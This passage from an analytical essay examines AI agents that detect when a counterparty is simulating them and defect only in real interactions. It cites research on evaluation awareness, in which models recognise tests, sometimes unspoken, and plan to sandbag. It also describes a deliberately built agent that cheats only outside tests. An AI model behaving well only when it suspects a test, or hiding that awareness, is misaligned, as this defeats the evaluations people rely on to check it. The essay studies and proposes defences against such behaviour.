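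Not knowing whether it is in a simulation restrains even an agent that wants to defect. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that must pass 1,000 tests before it gets 10,000 real tasks. If the assistant gains only from sabotage and can't tell tests from real tasks, it does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls this the disciplining effect of simulation.

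### An agent that recognises simulations

Suppose that B's agent cooperates when it recognises a simulation and defects otherwise, and that it recognises a simulation with probability *d*. A's FairBot cooperates if it takes its grounding branch, or if it simulates B and B recognises the simulation. The probability of this is ε + (1 − ε)*d*. B's agent always defects in the real interaction, so it earns 5 if A cooperates and 1 if A doesn't. Its average payoff is

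1 + 4[ε + (1 − ε)*d*].

With ε = 0.05:

| *d* | A cooperates | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 4.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

When B recognises 20% of simulations (*d* = 0.2), it earns 1.96, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so the trick isn't worth trying. At *d* = 0.8, B earns 4.24 and A gets almost nothing. B breaks even when it recognises about 47% of simulations.

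A more careful agent could profit from much weaker evidence. Suppose it normally cooperates and defects only when it notices some rare cue, such as a live price feed. Let the cue appear with probability *a* in the real interaction and *b* in a simulation. Defecting in the real interaction gains the agent 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Defecting in a simulation loses it 3, because A then defects and the agent gets 0 instead of 3, but A runs a simulation only 95% of the time. The agent therefore profits if 2*a* exceeds 2.85*b*, so the cue only has to be about 1.43 times as common in reality as in simulations.

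Running more simulations doesn't help A if the cue never appears in them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe an agent that passes every test and defects only when it sees such a "green flag". If the flag appears in one real interaction in ten, B earns 3.2 on average with this strategy, and A would see perfect cooperation whether it ran 300 simulations or 3,000.

### How often models recognise a test

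Nobody seems to have measured how well a language-model agent detects a simulation run by a counterparty. The closest evidence comes from safety research on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry that models behave well in tests only because they detect them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without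 being asked.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared tests with recreated real interactions. To recreate an interaction, they took a real ChatGPT conversation, removed the last reply and had a model write a new one. They then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each finished conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and for thoughts about how it was being overseen.

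| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real use, replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every ordinary test but classified replayed conversations almost exactly like real ones.

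How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In more ordinary tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested less than 5% of the time in every condition.

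A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in the internal activity of six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed it.

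Outsiders who see only a summary of a model's reasoning miss still more signs of evaluation awareness. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts in a betting task, but in only 2.6% of the summaries.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

There is good evidence that models sometimes act differently when they think they are being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct ones. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers strengthened or removed a model's internal signal of test awareness, and its safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced the results of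 alignment tests on current models. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The size of the effect is less clear, and none of these studies involved an agent that could profit by deceiving a counterparty. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test follows the same pattern as B's agent in the payoff example, though it may have no plan to exploit this pattern.

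### From safety tests to a counterparty's simulation

A would do very badly if B's agent could recognise its simulations as reliably as models recognise ordinary tests. Suppose B's agent cooperates when it thinks it is in a test and defects otherwise. Suppose also that it recognises 98.9% of simulations, which is GPT-5.2's lowest rate for any kind of test, and mistakes 5.38% of real interactions for tests. By the earlier payoff formula, B's agent would earn about 4.85. If A's simulation were as hard to recognise as a replayed conversation, the same agent would earn about 1.34 and would do far better by always cooperating.

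The lower figure is more relevant if A can copy B's actual situation. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A simulated forecast exchange need not contain anything that the real exchange lacks. However, the dummy opponent recommended earlier for measuring a grounding branch is itself a sign of a test, because few real firms withhold every forecast regardless of what their partner does.

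A model that suspects it is being tested may distort the result of a safety test. In a program game, however, B's agent is supposed to know that A may be simulating it, because that possibility makes defecting risky. A has a problem only if the agent can tell which of its runs are simulations.

Counterparties have a motive to deceive that developers testing their own models usually lack. B's owner could build an agent that detects simulations and acts differently in them, as Volkswagen built diesel cars that lowered their emissions during tests. The rates above come from models that weren't designed to detect simulations, so they don't limit what such an agent could do. A couldn't rule out this kind of deception by reading the agent's reasoning, since models often recognise tests without mentioning it there.

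### Differences that nobody intended

A copy can also behave differently from the real agent by accident. A may simulate B with the memory that B's owner supplied on Monday, but by Thursday the real B may have read an email about a late payment. A live tool may return a new price, or the model may have changed. Chauvin and colleagues reported rates of change for two providers, the higher of which was 2.2 changes a year. At that rate, a week-old copy has about a 4% chance of being out of date. Small numerical differences between runs can also make the copy act differently.

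An imperfect simulation can give a very inaccurate estimate of how an agent will behave. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one, and suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies.

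Accidental differences don't help B exploit A, but they can ruin a chain of simulations because every run above a mistake copies it. Suppose that two FairBots play each other, and that with probability *m* a simulated run returns "withhold" when the agent would really have shared. The probability that each one cooperates is then

ε / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − *m*)].

With ε = 0.05, a 1% error rate lowers cooperation from 100% to 84%, and a 5% error rate lowers it to 51%. Errors reduce cooperation less when chains are shorter. With ε = 0.2, a 1% error rate still leaves 96% cooperation, though a constant defector would then earn 1.8 instead of 1.2.

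### Making the calls identical

The direct solution is to give the real agent and its copies the same kind of input. For B's agent, a host could freeze the memory, the clock and all tool results at an agreed moment, then use that snapshot for every run, including the real one. The agent would return only "share" or "withhold", and the host would carry out the decision.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example in which two donors authorise a third party to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each donor submits a program that receives the amounts from the nested simulations and returns an amount to give. The programs have no other contact with the outside world, so the researchers are confident that, if the software has no security flaws, none could tell whether its answer counts. If the agents had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party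 would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

Such replicas may be possible for some tools. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees and used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

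This result is impressive, but a counterparty would rarely have such access to B's systems. The judge also read only finished sessions, whereas an agent could run experiments to check whether its tools were real.

Telling the agent that it isn't being tested is a much weaker remedy. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that writes a marker when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. A line in the prompt saying that the scenario wasn't an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a line describing the scenario as deployment had much less effect. An owner who wanted the agent to detect simulations could also tell it to ignore such lines.

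Identical calls therefore work best when the decision needs little contact with the outside world. The host must also make sure B's owner can't mark the real run. If the owner supplied the inputs separately for each run, it could hide a signal in the real run's inputs, such as an invoice number ending in 7.

### Drawing the real run by lot

A host can remove the need for a perfect imitation by deciding which run is real only after the agent has acted. It starts two runs of B's agent with the same inputs and independent random numbers, waits for both answers, and randomly picks one to be B's action. The other becomes the simulation result that A's program uses. The agent can't tell which run is real, because the host hasn't decided yet. Every cue is equally likely in both runs, so *a* equals *b*, and B loses more than it gains by defecting on any cue.

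The same method works when A wants several simulations. In the loan example, Alice needed four successful runs before it was safe to trust Bob's robot. A host could run the robot five times, pick one run at random to count as the real interaction, and let Alice trust the robot only if it cooperated in the other four.

Two agents that each want to respond to the other could play in rounds. In each round, both choose an action and the host then draws a number from 1 to 100. If the number is 5 or less, the host carries out the actions and the interaction ends. Otherwise, it shows each agent what the other chose, and they play again. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a game of this kind, in which payoffs depend only on the last round, gives the players the same incentives as their nested simulations and as an ordinary repeated game.

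There are 20 rounds and 40 agent runs on average, as many as when two FairBots play each other at ε = 0.05. If one agent defects once and the other then defects in every later round, the first has a 5% chance of earning 5 and otherwise gets at most 1. It therefore earns at most 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Neither side needs the other's weights or prompt, because each owner can run its own agent and send the host only its actions. The agents can also remember earlier rounds.

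Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents play in rounds, and the approach works only if they actually punish defection. The host can't announce a maximum number of rounds, because a known last round would cause the same problem as a finite seed.

The lot also works only for actions that the host can hold back until the draw, such as releasing a forecast or making a payment from escrow. The host can't recall an email that the agent has already sent to a customer. The draw must also not be rigged, and a public randomness beacon could supply it once the host has both answers.
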